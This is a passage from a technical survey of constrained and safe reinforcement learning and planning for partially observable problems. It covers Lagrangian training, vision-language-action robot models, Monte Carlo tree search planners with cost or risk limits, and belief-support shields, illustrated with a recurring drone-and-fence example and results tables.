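Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, e is the error in estimating values from experience, |A| is the number of actions, and ξ_l = ξ − (ĉ − ĉ_l) − δ(l) is the slack in the windowed problem. The terms with K shrink during training, and halving them takes four times as many iterations. Only a longer window, not more training, can reduce δ(l).

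Tightening the budget fully removes the first term of the excess cost but increases the reward shortfall. In the worked case with l = 11, if the best available margin ξ is 0.5, the full formula allows the windowed optimum to fall short by up to 6.5 out of a maximum possible reward of 10. The real loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

The theorem also lets iterations under budget offset those over it. If the cost is twice the budget in half the iterations and zero in the rest, as with the drone, the average excess is zero. Zaccaria and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers neither individual iterations nor the final policy.

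### Results on a small grid

The algorithm was tested on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal on the side opposite the start. At each step the agent receives one of five observations: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. The observation is correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise random, and the agent's moves are also unreliable. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the cost budget is 0.692.

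For comparison, a planner that knew the model and tracked the full belief earned a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. The best policy for an agent that sees its position earns 4.162 within the same budget, so on this grid hiding the position lowers the reward by about 18%. The learning algorithm had the following averages after 10,000 iterations.

| Window length | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost above the budget, trained without a limit |
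|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 | 1.504 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 | 0.922 |

Longer windows increased reward and reduced cost, as the theory predicts. But even with the longest window, the average cost was 34% over budget. The researchers did not tighten the limit in these runs, because that requires κ, which they did not assume was known. In separate runs with a window of length 3, tighter limits reduced both cost and reward.

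The window is probably not the only cause of the excess. With 10,000 iterations, the step size for λ was about 0.0011, so by the same calculation as for the drone, each unit of increase in λ from zero requires an average excess of about 0.09. The theorem's step sizes reduced the excess further, but they made the policy updates hundreds to thousands of times smaller at 1,000 iterations, and the reward improved much more slowly. Even with those step sizes, the guarantee is weak at this scale. For the window of length 3, the terms that shrink with K still allow an average excess of about 3.6 after 10,000 iterations, which is five times the budget.

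The results in the table also rely on evaluating each policy exactly in the windowed model, which an agent learning only from experience could not do. In a further test, the algorithm instead estimated values from 64 simulated runs per iteration, each 100 steps long, which came to about 64 million steps over 10,000 iterations for a grid with 49 cells. Both reward and cost were generally worse than with exact evaluation.

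### Learning from camera images

A table of windows is useless for a robot with a camera, because the robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Safe SLAC, a method published by Hogewind and colleagues in 2022, instead compresses images of 64 × 64 pixels into a latent state, a short list of numbers that it updates after every action. A model learns the latent state by predicting the next image, the reward and whether a violation occurs. Two other networks, called critics, use the latent state to estimate future reward and future cost, and the policy update uses both estimates.

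The researchers first tried to update λ from the cost critic's estimates, but these were so biased that the agent failed to learn safe policies. They then updated λ from the actual cost of each training episode instead. An error in the critic can still push the policy in the wrong direction, but λ keeps rising as long as the actual cost is over budget.

Safe SLAC was tested on six tasks from SafetyGym, a set of robot simulations that Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019. In each task, a robot has to reach a goal, or push a box to it, while avoiding hazards. The standard budget is a cost of 25 per episode, so a policy that counts as safe may still touch hazards repeatedly. Safe SLAC ended within budget on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, which used a four-legged robot, its cost was slightly over the limit. Tripling the learning rate for λ made it much safer on that task but reduced its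 reward. The paper gives the default for this learning rate as 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the text and 2 × 10⁻⁴ in its list of settings, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

On the box-pushing task, the policy was safe but made little progress. The box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the robot has to rely on memory alone. Methods that received sensor readings instead of images earned much more reward on this task. On a navigation task, the policy earned more reward using the latent state than using a window of recent images and actions, and both versions stayed within the cost budget.

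### Robots that follow instructions

More recent work applies the same training to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that has already learned household tasks and continues its training with Lagrange multipliers on safety costs. The model's input is a window of recent observations and actions.

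Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, draws on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes in which a robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. One of its hazards tests memory under partial observability. A "blind spot" violation occurs when the robot hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see. Such a violation depends on a sequence of events, but training assigns its whole cost to the last step, even though the mistake may have come much earlier. The researchers leave this problem to future work.

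SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than that of FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model for task success alone, and SafeVLA's success rates were slightly higher. The combined find-and-fetch task remained the hardest. On that task, SafeVLA had an average cost of 8.1 per episode, compared with 43.4 for FLaRe, and a success rate of 64%.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) reran SafeVLA on five simulated tasks, including the navigation and fetch tasks. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of fetch episodes, at an average cost close to the original figure. This suggests that many of the completed fetches in the original results included at least one violation.

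ShieldVLA argues that the multiplier oscillates, is sensitive to its settings, and penalises cost everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger. Its method instead learns a critic that estimates the worst safety margin the robot will encounter from now on. Where the critic's estimate indicates that the planned action is safe, training improves only the reward. Elsewhere it improves only safety, with a weight that rises and falls with the measured excess cost, so the method still has something like a multiplier.

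ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA on all five tasks, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions in its results table average about 47%. Its success rates were still low, from 32% to 68%, so on every task about a third or more of the episodes failed or included a violation.

Another experiment, on one navigation task, helps to separate the effects of the critic and the switching. With the new critic and an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, the cost was 7.8, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA and 6.9 for the full method, so most of the reduction in cost came without the switching. The success rate was 33% with the new critic and the penalty, 34% for SafeVLA and 54% for the full method, so success improved only when the switching was added. The critic has a weakness under partial observability,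 because its input is the current image, sometimes with the robot's joint readings. It gives the same output for two situations that look the same, even if an obstacle has just moved out of view in one of them.

*SafeDojo* (2026) tries to look further ahead by training a robot policy under constraints on future costs that a learned video model predicts.

### Single runs and the training period

A budget on expected cost implies little about any single episode. If the average cost is at most 25 and costs are never negative, Markov's inequality shows that the probability of an episode costing 250 or more is at most 10%, and the average alone gives no stronger guarantee. *VLSA* (2025) argues that constrained training treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary when the robot acts. The multiplier isn't used after training, so it can't respond if conditions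 change. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in one navigation task, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7.

The methods offer even less protection during training. Zaccaria and colleagues' algorithm starts with λ at zero, so its first policy update ignores cost. Safe SLAC takes 60,000 steps with random actions before it starts to learn. Zhang and colleagues seek out scenes that provoke unsafe behaviour, which is sensible in a simulator but would be reckless with a real robot in someone's home.

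*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for keeping every policy used during training within the budget. The method samples a set of models of how the robot might move, all plausible given the data so far, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a tightened budget under every model. With enough sampled models, and under assumptions about how smooth the true dynamics are, all the policies meet the budget with high probability. The method needs enough prior knowledge to identify at least one safe policy before learning begins. It still limits only the expected cost of each episode, and it assumes the robot observes its true state.

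## Planning under a cost or risk limit

Before the agent acts, a planner uses its model or simulator to discard plans that would exceed the limit. Offline planners compute a complete policy before the agent starts, while online planners choose one action at a time by searching ahead from the current belief.

### Solving the whole problem in advance

In 2008, Isom, Meyn and Braatz adapted dynamic programming to constrained POMDPs. In 2011, Kim and colleagues extended point-based value iteration to constrained problems. This method needs less computation because it calculates values only at a sample of beliefs, while an exact solution has to cover every possible belief. Later offline methods include gradient ascent on finite-state controllers, which are policies with a fixed amount of memory.

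Walraven and Spaan applied column generation to constrained POMDPs in 2018. The method keeps a list of policies with known expected reward and cost. A linear program finds the best random mixture of these policies within the cost limit. It also gives the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the extra reward gained by raising the limit by one unit. An ordinary POMDP solver then looks for a policy that scores higher than the mixture on the reward r − λc, and this policy is added to the list. The method stops when there is no such policy.

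Suppose the drone can take one reading before it decides, and the expected cost of leaving the fence can be at most 0.05. The first policy on the list is to always stay.

| Best mixture | Reward | λ | Policy added next |
|---|---|---|---|
| always stay | 0 | 0 | always forward |
| half always stay, half always forward | 0.5 | 10 | forward only after "3" |
| 5/8 forward only after "3", 3/8 always forward | 0.84 | 3.25 | none |

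The multiplier settles at 3.25, whereas in primal-dual learning it kept oscillating. It settles because the linear program mixes policies directly instead of relying on a changing multiplier to average them out.

The slow step is solving an ordinary POMDP each time. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023) write in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* that offline methods scale only to discrete problems with thousands of states. Online planners can handle larger problems because they consider only the beliefs the agent could soon reach. Undurti and How published an early online planner for constrained POMDPs in 2010. It searched a few steps ahead and used an offline solution to estimate the cost beyond that point.

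### Tree search with a multiplier

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for an explicit model. Its algorithm, CC-POMCP, needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation, a reward and a cost. It builds a tree in which each node is a possible future history. For every action a at a history h, the tree stores an average reward Q_R(h, a), an average cost Q_C(h, a) and the number of tries N(h, a). Each simulation has five steps.

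1. Draw a state at random from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree. At each node, choose the action with the highest value of Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a) + κ√(log N(h) / N(h, a)), and let the simulator produce the observation that leads to the next node.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and estimate its future reward and cost with a rollout, which means following some simple default policy to the end of the simulation.
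4. Update the averages and counts at every node along the path.
5. Compare the cost estimate at the root with the budget, and raise or lower λ as in primal-dual learning.

The square-root term in step 2 favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and κ sets how strongly. When time runs out, the planner chooses an action at the root. If several actions are about equally good, it chooses among them at random. After the agent acts and receives a real observation, the planner updates the belief and searches again.

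The drone's planner would start about 90% of its simulations from cell 3 and the rest from cell 4. The average cost of the action "forward" would be near 0.1, although the planner would not have calculated that probability.

This average can be far off after only a few simulations. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) argue that such searches are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only in the limit of infinite time. They add that a large multiplier slows the search by increasing the variance of r − λc. For the drone's forward move, the standard deviation of this quantity is 0.3λ. After 100 simulations, its average has a standard error of 0.3 at λ = 10 and 3 at λ = 100, while the reward at stake is 1.

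Continuous sensor readings cause a further problem. Two simulations almost never produce the same reading, so each one would create a new branch and the tree would never get deeper than one step. Two Stanford algorithms from 2023, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, solve this with progressive widening, which limits a node with N visits to about kN^α branches, with α between 0 and 1. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, the limit is 10 branches after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000. Once a node reaches its limit, the search revisits existing branches instead of adding new ones. The algorithms limit the number of actions in the same way, so the best or safest action may be missing from the tree.

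### One multiplier or many

CC-POMCP uses the same λ everywhere in the tree, although the right trade-off can differ from one history to another. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best plan is to take a risky first step and then be careful. The search avoids the first step if λ is high, and takes it but then keeps taking risks if λ is low, so neither setting explores the best plan.

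Their solution is to give every node its own multiplier. A new node starts with its parent's value and then adjusts it by comparing the cost below that node with the budget that remains there. If ĉ(h) is the budget at history h and c̄(h, a) is the average immediate cost of action a, the budget after the action is

ĉ(hao) = (ĉ(h) − c̄(h, a)) / γ,

where hao is the history h followed by action a and observation o. Dividing by γ offsets the discount on later costs. With γ = 0.95, an agent that spends nothing for 20 steps has nearly three times its original budget left.

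Stocco and colleagues compared the two versions on three tasks. In Constrained Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it or open a door. In Constrained LightDark, a robot on a line must work out its position before it stops at a goal. Its sensor works best near position 10, but positions above 12 incur a cost. The third task is to inject carbon dioxide underground without a leak.

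| Task | Budget | Multiplier | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | shared | −4.8 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger | 0.9 | per node | −16.2 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | shared | 30.3 | 0.092 | 10% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | per node | 28.0 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | shared | 3.9 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | per node | 3.9 | 0.001 | 90% |

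Separate multipliers clearly reduced the number of runs over budget on the first two tasks. But these problems constrain the average cost, and the shared multiplier already met that constraint on both tasks. On Tiger, the shared multiplier also earned much more reward, so it did better by the problem's own definition. The new method looks better only if the aim is to keep individual runs within budget, and a chance constraint would be a better way to state that aim.

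The new method made no real difference in ten runs on the carbon storage problem. Stocco and colleagues explain that when no cost is acceptable, one high multiplier is enough. They also warn that separate multipliers may take longer to converge, because each is updated from the simulations that pass through its own node.

### Searching over ready-made skills

The number of paths in a search tree grows exponentially with its depth. With three actions and two observations per step, there are 6¹², or about two billion, paths of twelve steps. Jamgochian and colleagues reduce the depth by searching over skills, which they call options. An option consists of a small controller, the beliefs from which it may start and a rule for when it stops. If each option lasts four steps and the tree still branches six ways at each decision, twelve steps take three decisions and there are 6³ = 216 paths.

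Their planner, COBeTS, also passes the remaining budget to each option. They prove that if every option keeps its expected cost within the budget it receives, the whole plan stays within the original budget. This holds however early the search stops, because even a poorly chosen option stays within its budget. The designer has to write options that meet their budgets. If the options exceed them, COBeTS relies on a multiplier, as the earlier planners do, and the guarantee no longer holds.

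Over 100 runs of Constrained LightDark, COBeTS earned an average reward of 68.6 at an average cost of 0.027, within the budget of 0.1. CPFT-DPW earned an average reward of 5.9 and CPOMCPOW −9.2. On two tasks with a robot vacuum cleaner, CPFT-DPW and CPOMCPOW failed to search deep enough to reach the goal and wandered instead. In a separate LightDark test where every option was within the budget at the start, COBeTS met the budget even with very few simulations, whereas CPFT-DPW needed many more.

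The comparison gives COBeTS an advantage because its options contain expert knowledge. One option moves the robot towards the light while keeping its uncertain position away from the forbidden region, which is most of what the other planners had to discover. The baselines' results also depend on their settings. CPOMCPOW earned −9.2 here but 30.3 in Stocco and colleagues' experiments, on what appears to be the same task.

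### Learned estimates in place of rollouts

A rollout estimates the cost of following the default policy, which may be much less safe than the policy the agent will follow. If the drone is in cell 4 and its rollouts choose among three actions at random, it leaves the fence on the first move with probability 1/3. A competent policy would never leave from there, so these rollouts greatly overestimate the danger of cell 4. Rollouts under a default policy that always stayed would miss the risk of any later forward move.

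Before the agent is deployed, *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains neural networks to predict future cost, using an accurate simulator that would be too slow for online planning. During the search, the planner adds the predicted cost to the cost already incurred along the path and removes the branch if the total exceeds the budget. This needs no multiplier at run time. On Rocksample, where a rover uses a noisy sensor to judge which rocks are worth collecting, C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-POMCP and broke the cost limit in fewer runs.

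The planner uses several networks to make a prediction about each action, and ignores the prediction when the networks disagree too much. The action then stays available, so uncertainty about an action makes it more likely to be allowed. When the researchers allowed only a small disagreement, the planner ignored most of the predictions and its average cost exceeded the limit. Allowing more disagreement brought the cost back within the limit.

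Errors in the training simulator also affect the trained networks. In one experiment, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the networks in simulators that overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor. The rover was less safe when the simulator overstated the accuracy by up to 32.5% than when it did so by up to 11.7%, because the networks had learned to rely on the sensor too much.

### ConstrainedZero

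*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a chance constraint on the whole mission. The designer chooses the limit Δ₀ on the probability of failure, for instance 0.01, and the reward includes no penalty for failure.

ConstrainedZero extends BetaZero, a planner that adapts the game-playing program AlphaZero to POMDPs. A neural network takes a summary of the belief, usually the mean and spread of each state variable, and outputs the expected future reward, a probability for each action, and the probability of failure from that point on. Training alternates between simulating episodes, in which tree search chooses the actions, and fitting the network to the results. Every step up to a failure gets the label "failed", which trains the network to predict failures in advance.

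During the search, the planner combines the immediate failure probability p with the network's estimate p′ of later failure:

p + δ(1 − p)p′.

With δ = 1, the formula gives the probability of at least one failure, assuming that failures now and later are independent. A smaller δ gives later failures less weight. Hidden states can make the independence assumption badly wrong. If there is a 10% chance that a fence is misplaced on the map, and this error would make all ten steps fail, the true risk is 10%, but the formula gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. When failures now and later cannot both happen, the formula underestimates the risk, though by no more than pp′ at each step.

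The tree stores the average of these values for each belief b and action a as F(b, a). A planner could simply reject every action with F(b, a) above Δ₀, but then there may be no action left. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each belief its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at Δ₀ and changes after every visit:

Δ(b) ← Δ(b) + η(err − Δ₀).

Here err is 1 if the failure estimate of the action just tried is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The planner also keeps Δ(b) between the lowest and highest failure estimates at that belief. If a drone in strong wind had an 8% risk from staying and 10% from going forward, the threshold would rise to at least 8% even with a target of 1%, so staying would remain available. When selecting an action, the planner uses the larger of Δ₀ and Δ(b), so adaptation can loosen the target but never tighten it.

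The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts an error bound according to how often recent errors have exceeded it. Moss and colleagues cite its convergence guarantee, but the update controls how often err = 1. Each update adds η(err − Δ₀), so if Δ(b) settles without hitting its upper or lower bound, err must equal 1 in a fraction Δ₀ of the visits. This determines how often estimates exceed a moving threshold during the search, but does not limit how often the agent fails. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold can lead to deviations from the target.

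They tested the planner on three tasks. In their version of LightDark, the robot fails if it stops more than one unit from the goal. In aircraft collision avoidance, modelled on the real system ACAS X, the aircraft can change its vertical speed by −5, 0 or 5 metres per second, and it fails if it is within 50 metres of the other aircraft's altitude when their paths meet. The planner loses a point for the first alert in an encounter and for each reversal of an earlier manoeuvre. In carbon storage, any leak is a failure. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with the failure rate first and the reward in brackets.

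| Version | LightDark (target 1%) | Collision avoidance (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% (13.1) | 0% (−0.74) | 5% (2.62) |
| Fixed threshold | 66% (27.5) | 3% (−1.00) | 69% (6.18) |
| Search without the network | 1% (1.9) | 32% (0.00) | 100% (6.87) |
| Network's action choice, no search | 1% (12.9) | 0% (−0.86) | 6% (2.45) |

The full method met all three targets. In collision avoidance, it lost less than one point per encounter and had no failures. The search without the network lost no points because it never issued an alert, but it failed in about a third of encounters. Most of the benefit appears to come from training, since the trained network did almost as well when the agent acted without search (last row).

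Surprisingly, the fixed threshold led to many more failures even though it is formally stricter. Moss and colleagues explain that without adaptation the algorithm doesn't take the outcomes of its actions into account. Its scoring of actions may also contribute. Their implementation gives every action over the threshold a score of zero, so if all of them are over it, the least dangerous one scores no better than the rest.

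The failure rates are also uncertain. An aircraft system that failed in 3% of encounters would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 encounters without a failure, so 100 encounters are too few to confirm a target of 1%, let alone the much lower rates that aviation requires.

On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, using failure penalties from 10 to 1,000 for BetaZero. ConstrainedZero gave a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero did with any of these penalties. The designer has to tune the step size η instead of the penalty. Larger values of η loosened the threshold faster and produced riskier policies with higher rewards. Moss and colleagues chose 10⁻⁵ for its stability.

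### Limits on every future belief

Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise ConstrainedZero for relying on a network whose error is unknown when reality differs from the training simulator. They use a form of probabilistic constraint developed earlier in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022). It separates uncertainty about the current state from uncertainty about future observations. The designer first sets a limit on the belief, such as "the probability of being outside the fence is at most 0.1". Future beliefs must then satisfy this limit with probability at least 1 − ε over the observations the agent may receive. If ε is zero, the limit applies after every possible observation.

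The limit on the belief could restrict how far outside the fence the drone would be in the worst 5% of cases, instead of restricting a probability. This would distinguish a slight crossing from a long flight over a road. Zhitnikov and Indelman also apply the limit to the belief after an action but before the next observation, because the drone has already crossed by the time its sensor detects a crossing.

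The planner removes unsafe actions from the tree and then corrects the averages they affected. Suppose the search has reached the belief after the reading "4" and has tried moving forward 10 times and staying 30 times. The average cost at this node is about 0.25 × 0.308 = 0.077. If the planner then rejects moving forward because its risk is 0.308, the true cost of the remaining plan is zero, but the old simulations still contribute 0.077 to every node above, along with reward that the drone can no longer earn. Without the correction, the planner would choose its first action using results from moves it will never make. The next section covers shields, which can prune a search tree in a similar way.

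Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that a version of their algorithm converges in probability at an exponential rate, meaning that the probability of a substantial error falls exponentially as the search continues. They also guarantee safety at any moment with respect to the part of the search tree built so far. In their simulated experiments, the method found much safer actions than a baseline, even with very few simulations, and these actions also had better objective values.

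The qualification about the tree matters most when the search is short. If the drone stays for one reading, each simulation has a 74% chance of producing "3", so there is a 22% chance that the first five all produce "3". The tree then has no branch for "4", and the plan "stay, then go forward" appears to have a risk of 2.7%, although its true risk is 10%. Replanning would correct this if the real reading was "4", since the drone could still choose to stay, but it would not help if the first action had already made a violation unavoidable.

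### Particles that miss the danger

All these planners also depend on the belief the search starts from. When there are too many states to update the belief exactly, the planner usually represents it by a set of sampled states, called particles. After each action, it moves every particle with the simulator, gives more weight to those that fit the new observation, and draws a new set according to these weights.

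ConstrainedZero used 500 particles on LightDark. If a dangerous state has probability 0.001, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 random particles is in it. When that happens, the planner assigns that state zero probability, and more searching won't reveal the danger because every simulation starts from a particle.

A state missing from the particle set can also stay missing after new readings make it more likely. After two readings of "3", the probability that the drone is in cell 4 is 0.007, so 100 particles drawn from this belief have about an even chance of including none in cell 4. If the next two readings are "4", the correct probability rises back to 0.1. But if the set has no particle in cell 4, the planner still estimates the risk of going forward as zero, because staying never moves a particle from cell 3 to cell 4 and reweighting cannot create one. Adding a few random particles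 at every step would prevent this, but the planner would then have to weight them sensibly.

### What remains of the budget

An online planner replans after every step and has to decide how much of the overall cost or risk limit each plan may use. If it allows every plan the full limit, the total can exceed that limit even though each plan stays within it. Suppose a planner looks ten steps ahead and accepts a 5% risk over that horizon. On a flight of 100 steps, it could take a 5% risk in each of ten successive stretches, for a total risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

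Subtracting past costs is better, but an agent that can't see its state may not know what costs it has incurred. COBeTS therefore subtracts the expected cost under the current belief. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) shows that subtraction is still not enough, even when the agent can observe the full state. In its example, the budget is 0.5 and an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the bad state, a cost of 1 is unavoidable. In the good state, the agent can earn reward by incurring some cost. The bad state alone contributes 0.5 to the expected cost, so any cost in the good state would exceed the budget. But the action itself has no cost, so CC-POMCP subtracts nothing and enters the good state with a budget of 0.5, all of which it uses. The total expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

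The correct update has to take into account the outcomes that did not happen. Kurečka and colleagues divide the budget Δ among the possible next states so that

Δ ≥ E[c + γΔ′],

where c is the immediate cost and Δ′ is the budget in the next state. In the example, the bad state gets a budget of 1 and the good state gets 0. To find such a division, their planner stores at each node a curve of the best reward available for every level of cost. For the drone with one reading, the corners of the curve are the three policies that column generation found, with costs of 0, 0.02 and 0.1. The planner can read the best mixture for any budget directly from the curve and needs no multiplier.

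With enough simulations per decision, Threshold UCT's expected cost provably exceeds the budget by no more than any chosen margin, provided some policy can meet the budget. In tests on a simulated map of Manhattan, where the agent accepts or refuses maintenance jobs with deadlines, Threshold UCT kept its average cost within the limit in 75% of configurations. CC-POMCP did so in 94%, but it refused almost all the jobs, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. Threshold UCT assumes that the agent sees the state. Its accounting rule should carry over to a POMDP if the planner treats each observation as another random outcome, but the proof does not cover that case.

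Under this rule, the drone's planner must more than double its budget after a bad reading to follow the best plan. With a budget of 0.05 before the reading, that plan has an expected cost of 0.027 after "3" and 0.115 after "4". If the planner kept the budget at 0.05 after either reading, its expected reward would fall from 0.84 to 0.78, and it would use only 0.033 of the 0.05 on average. The recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues forbids the increase. Stocco and colleagues suggest that their planner, which has separate multipliers, could also search under that constraint.

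## Shields computed from the set of possible states

A planner with a risk limit must track how much risk it has already used. A rule that accepts no risk is simpler to enforce, because the designer only needs to know which actions could ever lead to a violation. A shield blocks those actions, whichever policy proposes them. When the state is hidden, the shield blocks actions based on the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in. Junges and colleagues showed how to compute such shields for large POMDPs, and Carr and colleagues later combined them with deep reinforcement learning.

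### From possible states to allowed actions

Before the agent starts, a program computes the winning region W, the set of belief supports from which some policy is certain to satisfy the specification. While the agent runs, the shield updates the support B after every action and observation. It then works out which supports each action could lead to next, one for every observation that could follow, and allows the actions

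ν(B) = { a : every support B′ that a can lead to from B is in W }.

The function ν is a permissive policy, which means it gives a set of actions where an ordinary policy gives one. The agent may choose any action from this set.

For a rule that only forbids certain states, the program can find W by elimination. It starts with every support that contains no forbidden state. It then removes any support from which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Every remaining support then has at least one allowed action. A shield that checked only the next step could let the agent enter a support from which every action could lead to a forbidden state.

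In still air, the drone can always stay where it is, so every support within cells 1 to 4 is winning. At {3, 4}, the shield blocks forward, because the drone could end up in cell 5. At {2, 3}, forward leads to {3, 4}, which is winning, so the shield allows it.

Now suppose that a gust may push the drone one cell outward after each move, and that the docking station still stops it from going back past cell 1. From cell 4, staying could now take the drone outside the fence. Going back takes it to cell 3, or leaves it in cell 4 if there is a gust. A drone that always goes back therefore never leaves cells 1 to 4, so all the supports within those cells are still winning. But the shield now allows only back at {3, 4}. At {2, 3} it allows stay and back.

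If the gust can push the drone two cells, no support is winning, and the elimination takes three rounds. A policy that is certain to work from a set of possible cells also works from any subset, so if a single cell is losing, every support that contains it is losing.

| Round | Cells removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | every action could end outside the fence |
| 2 | 3 | every action could end in cell 4 or beyond |
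| 3 | 1 and 2 | every action could end in cell 3 or beyond |

### Why the probabilities do not matter

The elimination did not use the probability of a gust. A sequence of steps has nonzero probability exactly when each of its steps does, so the drone leaves the fence with probability zero exactly when no sequence of possible steps leads outside. Changing the chance of a gust from 20% to 0.1% does not change which sequences are possible. So only the support of the belief matters, as Junges and colleagues prove.

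The same is true of reaching a goal with probability one, though this is less obvious. Suppose a forward move succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the drone where it was. The probability that the drone still hasn't moved after k attempts is 0.99ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the drone is certain to move eventually. Any other positive probability gives the same result and changes only the waiting time. The average wait is 100 attempts here, and would be a million if the probability were one in a million.

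A winning region for a reach-avoid specification must therefore also be what Junges and colleagues call productive. From every support in the region, some sequence of allowed actions must be able to reach the goal with no risk of leaving the region.

Ignoring probabilities also makes these shields strict, since they treat a gust that happens once in a million steps like one that happens every second step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even very improbable events eventually happen over an unlimited time. For example, three two-cell gusts in a row carry the drone from cell 1 to outside the fence, whatever it does. If each step has a 1% chance of a gust, the chance of this on any given three steps is one in a million, but a drone that flew forever would certainly leave. A two-step flight from cell 1 can be completely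 safe, and Carr and colleagues note that shields can also be computed for a limited number of steps.

### What the model must contain

The shield needs to know which transitions are possible, and how accurate this knowledge has to be depends on the rule. Let T be the true transition function and T′ the one in the shield's model. For a rule that only forbids states, Carr and colleagues require that

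T(s, a, s′) > 0 implies T′(s, a, s′) > 0

for all states s and s′ and every action a. The model must contain every transition that can really occur, and it may contain others. If it leaves out the one-cell gust, the shield allows the drone to stay at {3, 4}, and the wind may carry it over the fence. If the model includes a gust that never happens, the drone is only more cautious than necessary. The sentence that introduces this theorem in the paper states the condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition has the right direction.

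A reach-avoid specification requires a model with exactly the true transitions, because a transition that exists only in the model may be the only route to the goal. Suppose a gate on the drone's route sometimes opens in the model but is locked in reality. The shield then lets the drone fly to the gate and wait there, which breaks no avoidance rule, but the drone never reaches the goal.

Carr and colleagues' theorems assume that the model's observation function is correct. If it is wrong, a reading can remove the true state from the support. For example, if the drone's sensor can report "cell 2" from cell 4 but the model excludes this possibility, one such reading removes cell 4 from the support, and the shield then allows the drone to move forward. A designer can avoid this by treating more readings as possible in each state, but then the readings rule out fewer states and the supports stay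 large, especially with a camera and neural network that may confuse almost any two states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead uses labelled data to estimate how likely each reading is in each state. The next section describes this method.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, because an outcome that never appears in a large sample may still have a probability slightly above zero. They therefore assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 300 tries without a gust rule out a gust with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The drone would need to repeat this for every combination of cell and action. Their method also relies on seeing the state, but a drone with a noisy sensor would not know for certain which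 cell it was in on each try.

### Finding the winning region

Elimination is easy for a drone with four safe cells, but the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states. One of Junges and colleagues' test problems, a 6 × 6 maze with 37 states, has about a billion supports. The section on verification covers how hard the problem is in general.

A shield has to check the possible states together. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. In the first, the exit is on the left and a pit is on the right, and in the second they are swapped. The robot can reach the exit safely if it knows which corridor it is in, but otherwise any move might end in a pit, so the support containing both corridors is losing.

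Junges and colleagues avoid listing the supports by searching for simple policies first. They write the problem as logical conditions and give it to a solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy them all. The solver selects which actions to take after each observation. These actions must never lead to a forbidden state, and every reachable state must have a possible next step closer to the goal. If the solver succeeds, they add the supports covered by its solution to the winning region.

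The search then restarts with an added move, a shortcut, which means "from here on, follow a policy already found". In one example, a small maze has a hallway with three branches that look the same. The middle branch leads to the goal and the outer two lead to traps. A robot that knows it is in one of the outer branches has to go north to the hallway, walk to the middle branch and go south. No policy without memory can do this, because the robot has to go north in one branch and south in another after the same observation. But the solver first finds a policy that works from the hallway, and it can then use the simple solution "go north, then take the shortcut" for the outer branches.

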